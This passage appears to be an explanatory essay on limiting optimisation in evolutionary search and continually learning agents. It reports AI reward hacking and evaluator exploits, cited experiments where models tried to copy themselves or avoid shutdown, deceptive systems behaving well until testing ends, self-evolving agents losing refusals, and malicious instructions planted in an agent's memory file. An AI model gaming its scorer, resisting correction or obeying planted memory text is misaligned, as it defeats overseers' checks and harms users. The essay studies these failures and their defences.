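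The guarantee also needs a safe base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. For program search, a language model's own output is an obvious candidate for the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions this choice because such output may include the actions of very capable or deceptive agents, which are riskier than ordinary human actions. It also argues that quantilizing adds little optimisation for the resources it uses, so developers would probably gain more from training a bigger model for longer.

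Carey points out that the bound also fails if the score leaves out large benefits as well as large harms. Say half of the base distribution does 100 points of unmeasured good and the other half does 100 points of unmeasured harm, so the average is zero. If the harmful half scores slightly higher, a quantilizer with q at 50% picks only from that half. If the unmeasured effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

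Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies, using recordings of people playing them. A car meant to reach a finish line earned reward for being far to the right, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Reinforcement learning on the proxy produced high proxy scores but poor results on the real task. The robot, for example, leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers, which imitated only the top-scoring human runs, did better on all three tasks.

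But imitating all the human runs worked about as well as quantilizing, or better, in most cases. Quantilizing clearly beat imitation only on the hopping robot task with q at 1%. In pinball, the one task where the guarantee applies, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Most of the protection in these experiments therefore seems to have come from staying close to human behaviour, and selecting the best of it added little.

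### Why the number of generations matters too

Taylor's bound covers a single choice, but an evolutionary search selects in every generation. The following extension is an inference from her bound, not a published theorem about evolution.

Two large searches start with the same candidates and use the same mutations. One picks its parents at random from the whole population, and the other picks at random from the top fraction q.

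1. In the first generation, selection makes any candidate at most 1/q times as common among the parents as it would be without selection.
2. Mutation works the same way in both searches, so the same limit holds for every kind of offspring.
3. The next round of selection can multiply the difference by 1/q again, which makes the limit (1/q)².

After g generations,

expected harm with selection ≤ (1/q)^g × expected harm with mutation alone

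If mutation alone would keep exploits at 0.05% of the population and q is 10%, the limit is 0.5% after one generation, 5% after two and 50% after three. After four it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. Even with q at 50%, the limit passes 100% in the eleventh generation, and Thompson's tone-detecting circuit took thousands of generations to evolve.

In real searches, exploits may spread much more slowly than the bound allows. But if candidates with an exploit always outscore those without one and pass it intact to their offspring, the exploit will spread at exactly the maximum rate until it fills the population. Recombination loosens the limit further because each child has two selected parents.

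A designer therefore has to limit the number of generations as well as q. To keep the total factor at 100 or below, the search can have one round of selection at 1%, two at 10% or six at 50%. This is another reason to draw independent programs from a language model where that works nearly as well as evolution, because the designer can then quantilize just once.

MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly outside evolution, in repeated games. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and shows that a computer can find the resulting policy efficiently, but it assumes independent costs. That assumption looks unrealistic for evolution, where a single exploit can affect every later generation.

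### Penalties for side effects

Quantilizing limits harm without identifying it. An impact penalty instead tries to measure how much a candidate disturbs its surroundings, so that the designer doesn't have to list every vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

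Here d measures how far the current state is from some baseline, and β sets how heavily a disturbance is penalized. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds an agent saves by walking through a vase, but not the large reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

The difficulty is choosing the baseline, because each of the obvious choices creates a problem.

| Baseline | What it compares the current state with | Problem | Example |
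| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | The agent prevents changes that other people make | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own work | It saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects the reward, then puts the vase back |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent pays nothing for delayed damage | It puts a vase on a belt, and the vase breaks a few steps later |

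The inaction baseline could bring back the problem of the heap-making robot. If the robot had never acted, the dirt would still be on the floor, so a penalty for every difference from that world would encourage the robot to collect its reward for cleaning and then tip the dirt out again. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) adds that undoing an action can itself do harm that this baseline ignores.

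Krakovna and colleagues fix the stepwise baseline by comparing what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on with what would happen if it had also skipped its latest action. The vase breaks only in the first case, so the agent is penalised when it puts the vase on the belt. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses a stepwise baseline, but penalises only negative effects.

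The designer must also choose d. A simple version asks whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability instead measures how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

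In the simplest case, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. A room with ten places for the robot to stand and two vases, each whole or broken, has 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 states, all reachable while both vases are whole. Breaking one vase makes 20 of those states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both makes 30 unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75.

In small gridworlds, Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent using this measure with the improved stepwise baseline avoided interference, undoing and indifference to the amount of damage. They also succeeded with a related measure that tracks how well the agent could still pursue various other goals. They describe avoiding these behaviours as a bare minimum and say that other bad incentives may remain.

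An evolutionary search could subtract the same kind of penalty from a candidate's fitness. In a simulated office, the inaction baseline would be easy to compute, because the evaluator could rerun the simulation with the robot switched off. The average over all states would be much harder to compute, because 50 objects that can each be whole or broken give about 10¹⁵ states before counting the robot's positions. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) concludes that impact measures work only in fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, partly because they require observing the state of the world.

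A low penalty also doesn't mean that a system performs well. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that these baselines are reference points for measuring impact, not performance. A robot that never leaves its dock has no impact, and neither does a program that scores well by returning an empty list.

### Checks on the output and the code

When programs exploit their evaluator, the search needs limits on what they may return and what they may edit. Such a limit can be small. The cache-compression project lacked an output check, and counting the returned tokens was enough to expose the exploit.

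Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, which advises AlphaEvolve users, lists several checks. The right-hand column gives the kind of exploit each check should make harder.

| Check | Exploit it addresses |
| --- | --- |
| Compare the code outside the editable block with the original | Changes to locked code, as in the cache-compression run |
| Reject programs that use certain commands, including ones that reach the operating system or run text as code | Tampering with files or with the evaluator |
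| Keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see | Exploits written by reading the scoring code |
| Run each program twice on the same input and compare the results | High scores that depend on randomness |
| Look for programs that finish in microseconds | Stored answers |
| Test the winners on held-out data after the search | Solutions that work only on the data used for scoring |

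None of these checks is certain to stop the AlphaEvolve exploit that redefined the length of a list. That exploit doesn't need any of the commands on Google's list. The evaluator could block it by copying the items into an ordinary list and counting them there. Checks on code work best against known tricks, while checks on output can block tricks nobody has thought of, if the designer knows what a valid output must look like.

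Google also recommends fixed random seeds, so that a program always gets the same score. This keeps programs from winning by luck, but it also lets them adapt to one fixed set of inputs, as Ofria's Avida organisms did. The held-out test at the end is therefore essential when seeds are fixed.

How the evaluator treats broken rules involves a similar trade-off. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit to guide the search, such as 0.8 for a program that passes four tests out of five. It suggests turning even strict requirements into penalties that shrink as a program gets closer to meeting them. But in its advice on reward hacking, Google warns that AlphaEvolve may break a rule despite the penalty if doing so still gives a higher score, and recommends raising the penalty substantially if this happens.

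In the cache-compression example, keeping every token instead of 17% of them raised the score by about five points. A penalty of six points times the share of tokens kept beyond 17%, here 0.83, would have roughly cancelled that gain. But a program that kept 20% would lose only 0.18 points, and might well gain more than that in accuracy. A sensible compromise is to use graded penalties during the search and then reject any final program that breaks a strict requirement even slightly.

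### A second agent that looks for hacks

Google gives no measurements of how well its advice works. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) measures the effect of one safeguard in a system called Vesper. In Vesper, coding agents write candidate programs and an evaluator scores them. A second agent then reads each program and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs that it flags can't become parents, so later programs can't inherit their tricks.

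The task was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, making the sum of their radii as large as possible. AlphaEvolve's best result was about 2.636. Every run had a budget of 40 million tokens. Each row below covers four runs, and the coding agents could consult a database of past attempts in only two of them.

| Model writing the programs | Second agent | Programs per run | Flagged as hacks | Best valid score |
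| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | On | 568 and 338 | 16.6% and 7.8% | 2.63110 and 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Off | 742 and 452 | Not checked | 2.63599 and 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | On | 87 and 101 | 0% and 0% | 2.61232 and 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Off | 90 and 110 | Not checked | 2.63598 and 2.63586 |

With the stronger model and no second agent, the highest raw scores exceeded 10¹⁰. Such scores are impossible because the sum of the 26 radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88, when the circles' total area is at most 1. Ishibashi and colleagues excluded every score above 3 from those results before reporting the best.

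The second agent kept impossible scores out of the results, but it did not lead to better solutions than running the search without it and discarding impossible scores afterwards. Ishibashi and colleagues write that detection improved the stronger model's results, but the best scores with and without detection are identical to five decimal places in one setup, and the best score is lower with detection in the other. For the weaker model, they suggest that checking used tokens that could have gone to generating more programs. But the runs with checking produced only 3% to 8% fewer programs, and the sets of runs were small, so chance may explain much of the difference.

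The study doesn't report how many flagged programs were actually hacks, so we can't tell how often the second agent was wrong. It flagged none of the roughly 375 programs that the weaker model wrote in the runs with checking, so it doesn't raise false alarms constantly. But the second agent was itself GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, and it may have been less accurate on the stronger model's code. A false alarm removes a legitimate program, and all its possible descendants, from the search.

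Hacks that the checker misses also matter, because selection would favour hacks it can't recognise, as happened with Ofria's filter. In one setup with the stronger model, the checker flagged an average of 92 programs per run. If it caught 19 hacks out of 20, about five more per run would have entered the pool of parents.

A cap on impossible scores takes fewer resources and raises no false alarms, but it works only when the limit on possible scores is known. It would not have caught the cache-compression exploit, whose score of about 96 was possible. A second agent is most useful for problems like that one, where the score looks plausible and the designer hasn't thought of the right output check. Vesper's single task doesn't test this case because its impossible scores are easy to recognise.

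### Does general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation?

Output checks need a designer who can describe a valid output, which is much harder for an AI system that people use for almost anything. Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a limit on optimisation itself. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training never satisfies its objective perfectly, because models are finite, data are limited and training stops short of the best solution.
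2. The objective never captures everything that the developers want.
3. Strong optimisation can make this gap harmful, and nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.
4. Staying in operation, gaining resources and resisting correction help an agent achieve almost any goal, so optimisation tends to favour them.
5. Continued optimisation could therefore produce systems that people can't control, and the loss of control could be irreversible.

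Besides stopping early to leave a safety margin, they suggest restricting the model's capacity so that it can't improve beyond a certain point.

The first step shows that a trained model is imperfect, which is far from showing that it is dangerous. Maier and colleagues list early stopping as one cause of this imperfection and later recommend it as a remedy. Both claims can be right, because a model that falls short of a flawed objective may be better than one that meets it. But in that case, imperfect training isn't a danger in itself.

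The argument depends most on the fourth step. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models tried to copy themselves elsewhere or avoid being shut down, and they acknowledge that some critics dispute whether such goals are inevitable. The experiments show that current systems can behave this way under certain conditions, but not that more optimisation makes the behaviour the normal outcome.

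The most practical objection is that nobody knows where to set the limit. A safety margin requires an estimate of the breaking point, and the third step is that developers can't locate it. A proposed limit could be far too strict or already too late. The more precise methods have the same problem. A quantilizer needs a value for q, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) lists a quantilizer that adjusts its own threshold as an open problem. An impact penalty needs a value for β, and the stopping rule that Karwowski and colleagues derived needs an estimate of how inaccurate the proxy is.

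*Embedded Agency* argues that some failures are invisible at low levels of optimisation, so developers who wait for signs of trouble before setting a limit may set it too late. A system that works against its designers' measure has reason to behave well until testing is over, and such a system may not appear until the search is powerful enough to produce it.

Limiting a model's capacity should remove exploits that take skill, and the weaker model in the Vesper experiment had no flagged hacks. But many exploits are as simple as the one in the cache-compression program, and a limit that left a model too weak to solve the task as intended could make the search more likely to favor them.

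Given the objection about where to set the limit, developers can't claim to know a safe threshold, but they still have reason to be cautious when a failure can't be undone. The researchers on the cache project could let their search run too far because they had saved the honest program and lost only computing time. A developer whose system resists correction might not get a second attempt. It can be reasonable for that developer to stop well before any measured decline and accept a less capable system, as long as they admit that the exact limit is a judgement about how much risk to take.

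## Should an evolved system keep learning after its task is learned?

A controller that can learn may keep changing after the search that produced it ends, so the designer also has to decide when that learning should stop. The fitness score is less helpful for this decision because the learning follows a separate signal, such as dirt found or energy gained.

### How evolution produces a learner

Evolution favours a learning rule when candidates with the rule outscore those without it. This happened in Ellefsen's experiments, where the poisonous foods changed every generation. Learning can also help evolution when the task never changes, even though children don't inherit what their parents learned.

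The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed how in a 1987 paper, *How learning can guide evolution*. They imagined a network with 20 connections, each either on or off, where only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations is useful. Evolution alone can't approach that combination gradually, because a network with 19 correct settings scores no better than one with none. They therefore let each gene turn a connection on, turn it off or leave it open. During its life, an individual tries random settings for its open connections, up to 1,000 times. The sooner it finds the right combination, the more offspring it can expect.

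An individual with ten correct inherited settings and ten open ones has 1,024 combinations to try, so it has about a 62% chance of succeeding within its lifetime. One with 15 correct settings and five open ones has 32 combinations and needs about 32 tries on average. It will usually leave more offspring, so selection favours inheriting more correct settings. Over generations, inherited settings replace many of the learned ones, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. The replacement slows before it is complete, because an individual with only two or three open connections learns them almost at once and gains very little from inheriting them.

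If the task is stable, a long search may produce a system that needs little learning, and freezing it may do little harm. But the designer should freeze it only after it has learned, because a copy frozen at the start of its life would still have its last few connections set at random.

### When learning works against evolution

Learning can also work against selection. *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008) describes a simulated world with no fitness function. Its agents live on a grid, eat plants for energy, die when their energy runs out, and decide for themselves when to mate. Each agent inherits preferences among actions, which stay fixed for life and pass to its children. It also has learned preferences, which disappear when it dies. Reinforcement learning adjusts the learned preferences according to how much energy the agent gains or loses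 from each action.

In one version, the world started with 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones, and eating a poisonous plant drained twice the energy that an edible one provided. With evolution alone, the population survived for only about 1,000 time steps. Agents couldn't mate before the age of 1,000 steps, and the oldest started at age 365, so evolution had hardly any time to work.

Adding learning kept the population alive longer, but it had almost died out after 15,000 steps. Each parent gives a third of its energy to its child, so mating was usually the most heavily punished action, and the agents learned to avoid it. They mated about once every 3,000 steps, but their average age was only about 1,000 steps. The remaining matings came from agents that hadn't yet learned to avoid mating, or from the random choices the learning method makes to explore.

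Griffioen and colleagues then replaced the energy cost of mating with a fixed reward, but only in the learning signal. The populations now survived to the end of the simulation. Even a reward of zero was enough, because almost every other action had a negative reward. But many agents survived by learning to do nothing, which saves energy, rather than by learning which plants to eat. Learning kept poor eaters alive and so hid their inherited weakness from selection, which is known as the hiding effect.

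In a second version, poison took away only as much energy as food provided, and evolution alone could sustain the population. Agents without lifetime learning improved their diet faster than agents with it, but their share of correct meals later fell. The population had reached its maximum size and the agents had stored enormous amounts of energy, so eating well mattered less and mating mattered more. Selection continued after the agents had evolved to eat correctly, and it began to undo that behavior.

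Energy left out something the population needed, though it probably looked like a safe learning signal because an agent without energy dies. Griffioen and colleagues suggest putting the mating reward in the genome so that evolution can tune it. That might well produce a better reward, but not one that a designer chose.

### Can a search for one task produce a system with its own objective?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through options, such as plans, for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching.

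A training process is also an optimizer, and it might produce a system that is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. The training process selects the system for its results, so the mesa-objective only has to produce good results in training. Suppose a system learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. Its objective might be to reach doors or to reach red things, and its training score would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

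A system can have an objective without continuing to learn. Even when frozen, it can still search through plans every time it acts, so freezing it would preserve a wrong objective along with everything else.

Even a narrow task could produce such a system. For example, if the task is to get through one long, complicated maze, a program that finds a path through any maze can be shorter than one that lists every turn. A search that strongly favours short programs may therefore find the general program, even though it has tested candidates on only one maze.

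Varied tasks create a similar pressure, which Hubinger and colleagues describe with a simple model. A training process has P bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the set of possible systems. It faces N different situations, each needing its own behaviour. It can tune the behaviour for each situation in advance, or spend f(x) bits on building a system that does x bits of searching by itself whenever it acts. The total optimization applied to each situation is

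(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, which raises the total only from 100 bits to 102.5. With 50 situations, the best x is 25, which raises it from 20 bits to 32.5. The gain is larger with more situations because prior tuning has to be spread over all of them, while a system that can search applies its whole effort to the one it is in.

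Memory and a large capacity should also make an internal search more likely, as long as a path of small improvements leads to it. Limiting the system's running time, restricting it to narrow tasks, or giving it a ready-made search procedure should make an internal search less likely.

These conditions are hypotheses, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the actual conditions were very poorly understood. They also didn't think the systems of the time produced dangerous mesa-optimizers. For evolutionary search, the maze argument depends on how strongly the search favours short programs. An easily reached behaviour, such as the spinning of Watson and Ficici's light-seeking robots, needn't have the shortest description.

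### Is evolution a fair comparison?

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their claim with an analogy to humans, which they don't expect to survive intense scrutiny. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but people pursue their own aims and sometimes decide not to have children. The agents that stopped mating fit this analogy better than most AI systems do, although they followed learned preferences and didn't search through plans.

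Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues that developers are unlikely to build artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) the way evolution built the brain. In that analogy, an automated search does most of the design and produces an inner algorithm that is intelligent without further help from the search. Byrnes thinks automated search is best for algorithms that are very complicated but take little computing to run, such as those that recognise objects in pictures. But learning algorithms take a lot of computing and rest on fairly simple principles, so people design them. He prefers to compare the human genome to the code that programmers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run.

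Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, emphasises the difference in speed. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step that evolution takes. For most of history, nearly all this learning was lost at death. When culture began to preserve even a little of it, human abilities grew far faster than evolution could have improved them. AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, so Pope expects no similar jump from the same cause. To recreate it, they would have to do all of the following:

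1. Build an inner learner whose objective doesn't mention what people want.
2. Give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process.
3. Let it run without supervision or limits.

Both arguments are persuasive about ordinary AI training but less so when a designer evolves a learner. Byrnes's point about how much computing evolution requires still applies, because every candidate needs time to learn before anyone can score it. This is a good reason not to evolve learners from scratch, but it doesn't make an evolved learner safer. Byrnes expects difficult problems with learned objectives however developers build general AI.

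Pope's first condition is easy to meet by accident, as the energy reward shows. His second condition isn't met during a typical search. Agents in the mating experiment lived for at most 7,300 steps, which limited the imbalance to the thousands. But the imbalance grows if the designer ends the search and leaves the learning on. A robot that updates itself twice a second makes about 63 million updates in a year, while selection makes none. If nobody supervises the robot, the third condition is met as well.

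Pope also argues that each person learns afresh, so people in different environments are the products of different training runs, and modern humans aren't a trained system behaving oddly in a new environment. The same is true of evolved learners. If a designer tests a robot after it has learned in one office and then sends a fresh copy to another, the copy will learn something different, and the designer can infer less from the tests about how it will behave.

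### The case for never stopping

The designer could avoid this problem by freezing a robot that has already learned and using copies of it everywhere. Those copies would behave as the tested robot did, at least in similar conditions. But a frozen robot can't adapt when its brushes wear out or people move the furniture.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi argue in *Position* (2026) that many deployed systems should never stop learning. They accept that a fixed system is fine for a problem it can solve completely, such as checkers, which a program already plays perfectly. Most real environments are too complex to solve completely, and they keep changing. Equipment wears out, goals shift, events occur that training didn't cover, and the system's own actions alter its surroundings. A system that still receives a reward signal could use it to adapt. If its designer freezes it, its performance falls until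 somebody notices and retrains it, and then begins to fall again.

Behdin and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated pendulum that an agent must swing upright and balance. In one version, rust builds up in the joint over 250,000 time steps. They compare an agent that keeps learning with frozen copies taken every 30,000 steps. The later frozen copies do as well as the learner when the joint stays clean, but get worse as it rusts because they never learned to push hard enough. The learner stays close to the best possible performance despite the rust. Repeating the experiment 30 times gave the same pattern.

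They also describe two commercial systems. Cursor Tab suggests code to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect users' reactions and release an updated model every one and a half to two hours. A model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that continuously learns how to match drivers with passengers. Lyft credits it with millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in additional revenue a year.

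The Lyft result is more convincing than the Cursor one because Lyft tested the system by alternating between matching policies in normal operation. The Cursor figures don't show how much of the gain would have come from training once on the same feedback instead of continuously.

Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed system in a changing world either degrades, which can be dangerous, or needs human intervention, which carries its own risks. They are answering the usual objection to continued learning, that a fixed system is safer because its developers can test it thoroughly. Though incomplete, their argument is correct. For example, Thompson's circuit was no longer evolving, and it began to fail when the room cooled down.

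They acknowledge that their argument depends on a reward signal the designer can trust, but their examples of reliable feedback, which are clicks, revenue and accepted suggestions, are all proxies. A user may accept a suggestion that contains a security flaw, and a learner rewarded for acceptance will then produce more like it. The pendulum task doesn't test this problem, because its reward measures almost exactly what the designer wants. With a weaker proxy, a system that keeps learning can over-optimize the proxy for as long as it is in use.

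### How goals could change after release

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 analysis, focuses on agents built on language models and describes three ways their goals could change after release.

Before release, a company can remove training examples that teach bad habits, but it loses that control if the agent keeps learning afterwards, because the agent then learns from whatever its job rewards. The analysis compares such an agent to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time.

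An agent might also revise its goals by reasoning about them. For example, if its instructions to be helpful and to be honest conflict, it could decide to put one above the other. That decision would disappear at the end of the conversation unless the agent stored it in a lasting memory, where it could affect everything the agent does later.

Finally, goals could spread between copies of an agent that share a memory. Goals that lead an agent to influence other copies would spread more easily, a form of selection that no designer set up.

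These are mostly arguments about future systems, and the analysis acknowledges that other researchers disagree about whether agents will reflect on their goals. Its point about testing is stronger. Developers can run a fixed model through thousands of scenarios before release, but they cannot easily recreate in advance the months of connected experiences that a learning agent will accumulate, so tests are a less reliable guide to the agent that people end up using.

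The risk depends on the kind of learning. An agent that can change without limit, in ways nobody can read, is much more dangerous than one that can change only a little and records what it learns in a text file. Readable memories could make an agent safer, because a monitor could check what it has learned as well as what it does. Developers could also correct a mistake soon after the agent makes it.

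### What happened to agents that improved themselves

Experiments have already found some changes of this kind. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested language-model agents that improve themselves by retraining the model, saving lessons in memory, writing tools for later use, or rearranging the steps in their work.

The table shows two of the experiments. In the memory experiment, an agent worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that helped. In the workflow experiment, a search ran for 20 rounds to find a better sequence of steps for writing code. Shao and colleagues then gave both agents requests for harmful programs and compared the results with those from before the agents had learned.

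| What changed | Harmful requests refused, before → after | Harmful requests that succeeded, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

Neither experiment changed the model's parameters. In the workflow case, the winning design produced three answers and combined them. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer. For a harmful request, the most detailed answer could be a working attack instead of a harmless imitation. The search had selected workflows for their coding results, and its score didn't measure whether they refused harmful requests.

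Some changes were gradual and others sudden. Two models that trained themselves on coding problems became steadily less safe over 200 steps. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then collapsed by round 60. In between, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it learned to associate refunds with good ratings. (That test used only ten queries at each check, so the exact timing is uncertain.)

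A larger memory test covered 40 situations in sales, service, medicine and finance. When the models had stored records of what had earned good feedback, they acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases on average. One medical agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the records, the models did nothing unsafe. But Shao and colleagues wrote the records by hand, so the test shows what misleading memories can do but doesn't measure how often agents acquire them.

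The evidence on tools is weaker still. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a tool for one task and reuse it in another that called for more care. Averaged over eight models, 65.5% of the cases were unsafe. The study had no comparison group of agents that wrote a new tool each time, so it isn't clear how much of the danger came from reuse.

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, criticise the earlier study for comparing averages before and after learning, which can't show that a particular lesson caused a particular failure. They built 48 sequences of personal-assistant tasks. In each, an agent does ordinary tasks and may update its instructions, its memory or its tools. They then switch updating off and give the same safety tests to the agent and to a copy that never learned. For example, an agent might learn from a user's feedback to give complete information, and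 later send an outsider details they don't need.

With all three models that Das and colleagues tested, the agents that had learned failed some safety tests that their paired non-learning copies passed. The learning agents also completed more tasks in every comparison but one. These results can't show how common such failures are, because the researchers started from tests that the non-learning copy had passed and revised the tasks up to five times to find ones that only the learning agent failed. The experiment does show that ordinary feedback, without an attacker, can lead to an unsafe habit.

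### Scheduled updates and retesting

A designer can let one copy of a system keep learning in private, test it, and release a frozen snapshot. This is a middle course between freezing the system forever and letting it change without checks. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls it plausible that AI companies will do this with their most flexible agents, releasing snapshots as often as they can test them thoroughly.

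Testing then limits how fast the released system can adapt. If a full set of tests takes 24 hours and the system updates every two hours, it will have changed 12 more times before the results arrive. The designer can update it less often, or run a shorter test that will miss more problems.

The choice of baseline also matters, because comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. Suppose every update lowers an agent's refusal rate by one percentage point, and the designer rejects any update that lowers it by more than two. After 30 updates, the rate has fallen by 30 points, yet every update has passed the test. The gradual decline in the self-training experiments suggests that this could happen in practice. Comparing each version with the original tested one would catch it.

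A retest should include situations unlike the ones the agent learned from. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents learn from harmless household tasks and then receive a separate set of harmful household instructions. Changes to text files need retesting too, even if the model stays the same. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) reports that Cisco researchers put malicious instructions in the memory file of a coding agent, Claude Code. The instructions changed its behaviour in later sessions and on other projects.

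### Going back

A designer who has saved earlier versions of the system can restore one if a retest fails. Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback policy ready for this purpose. In the refund experiment, a designer who tested every ten rounds could have gone back to round 50 and lost only ten rounds of learning. But this would not have recovered the refunds already paid, so the time between tests should depend on how much damage the system can do before the next one.

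Restoring a whole version also discards good lessons. If the memory consists of separate entries, the designer can look for the bad one. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes a way to do this with a series of 40 database tasks. The experimenters freeze the memory after task 30, then run the last ten tasks with the complete memory and again with one entry removed. They repeat this comparison five times for each entry. If results improve without an entry, that entry was probably harmful. Testing 100 entries would take 100 × 10 × 5 × 2 = 10,000 task runs, and testing them one at a time can miss two that are harmful only in combination.

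### Letting only part of the system learn

The designer can also freeze most of the system and let the rest learn. Many self-improving agents already work this way, with a fixed model and a changeable memory. If the memory goes wrong, deleting it restores the agent that the designer tested.

This makes the learning easier to read and undo, but behaviour can still change a lot. The agent whose refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% had learned only written strategies. When Shao and colleagues told it to treat its memories as references rather than rules, the rate rose only to 66.9%.

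Checking the lessons themselves seems to work better. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save procedures from past tasks as reusable skills. An agent that completes an unsafe task may save the unsafe procedure inside a useful skill, then repeat the harm during a harmless task. This happened in 15 of the 21 combinations of agent and learning method tested. When the researchers added one check for saving a skill and another for retrieving it, harm in later sessions fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, and performance on harmless tasks during learning changed by no more than 0.4 points. As with Ofria's filter in Avida, whatever the checks miss could still build up.

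The designer could let the office robot keep learning where the furniture is and how hard to press a worn brush. Both change often and are easy to measure, and mistakes in either are easy to undo. The command for emptying the bin should stay fixed and work only at the dock, because a robot that could relearn it might go back to dumping dirt in heaps so it can collect it again. The designer could also leave out the memory that sends the robot back to places where it once found dirt, since the robot can create that signal itself. If the robot worked around patients in a hospital, it would be reasonable to freeze everything, accept slightly dirtier floors, and retrain it on a schedule.
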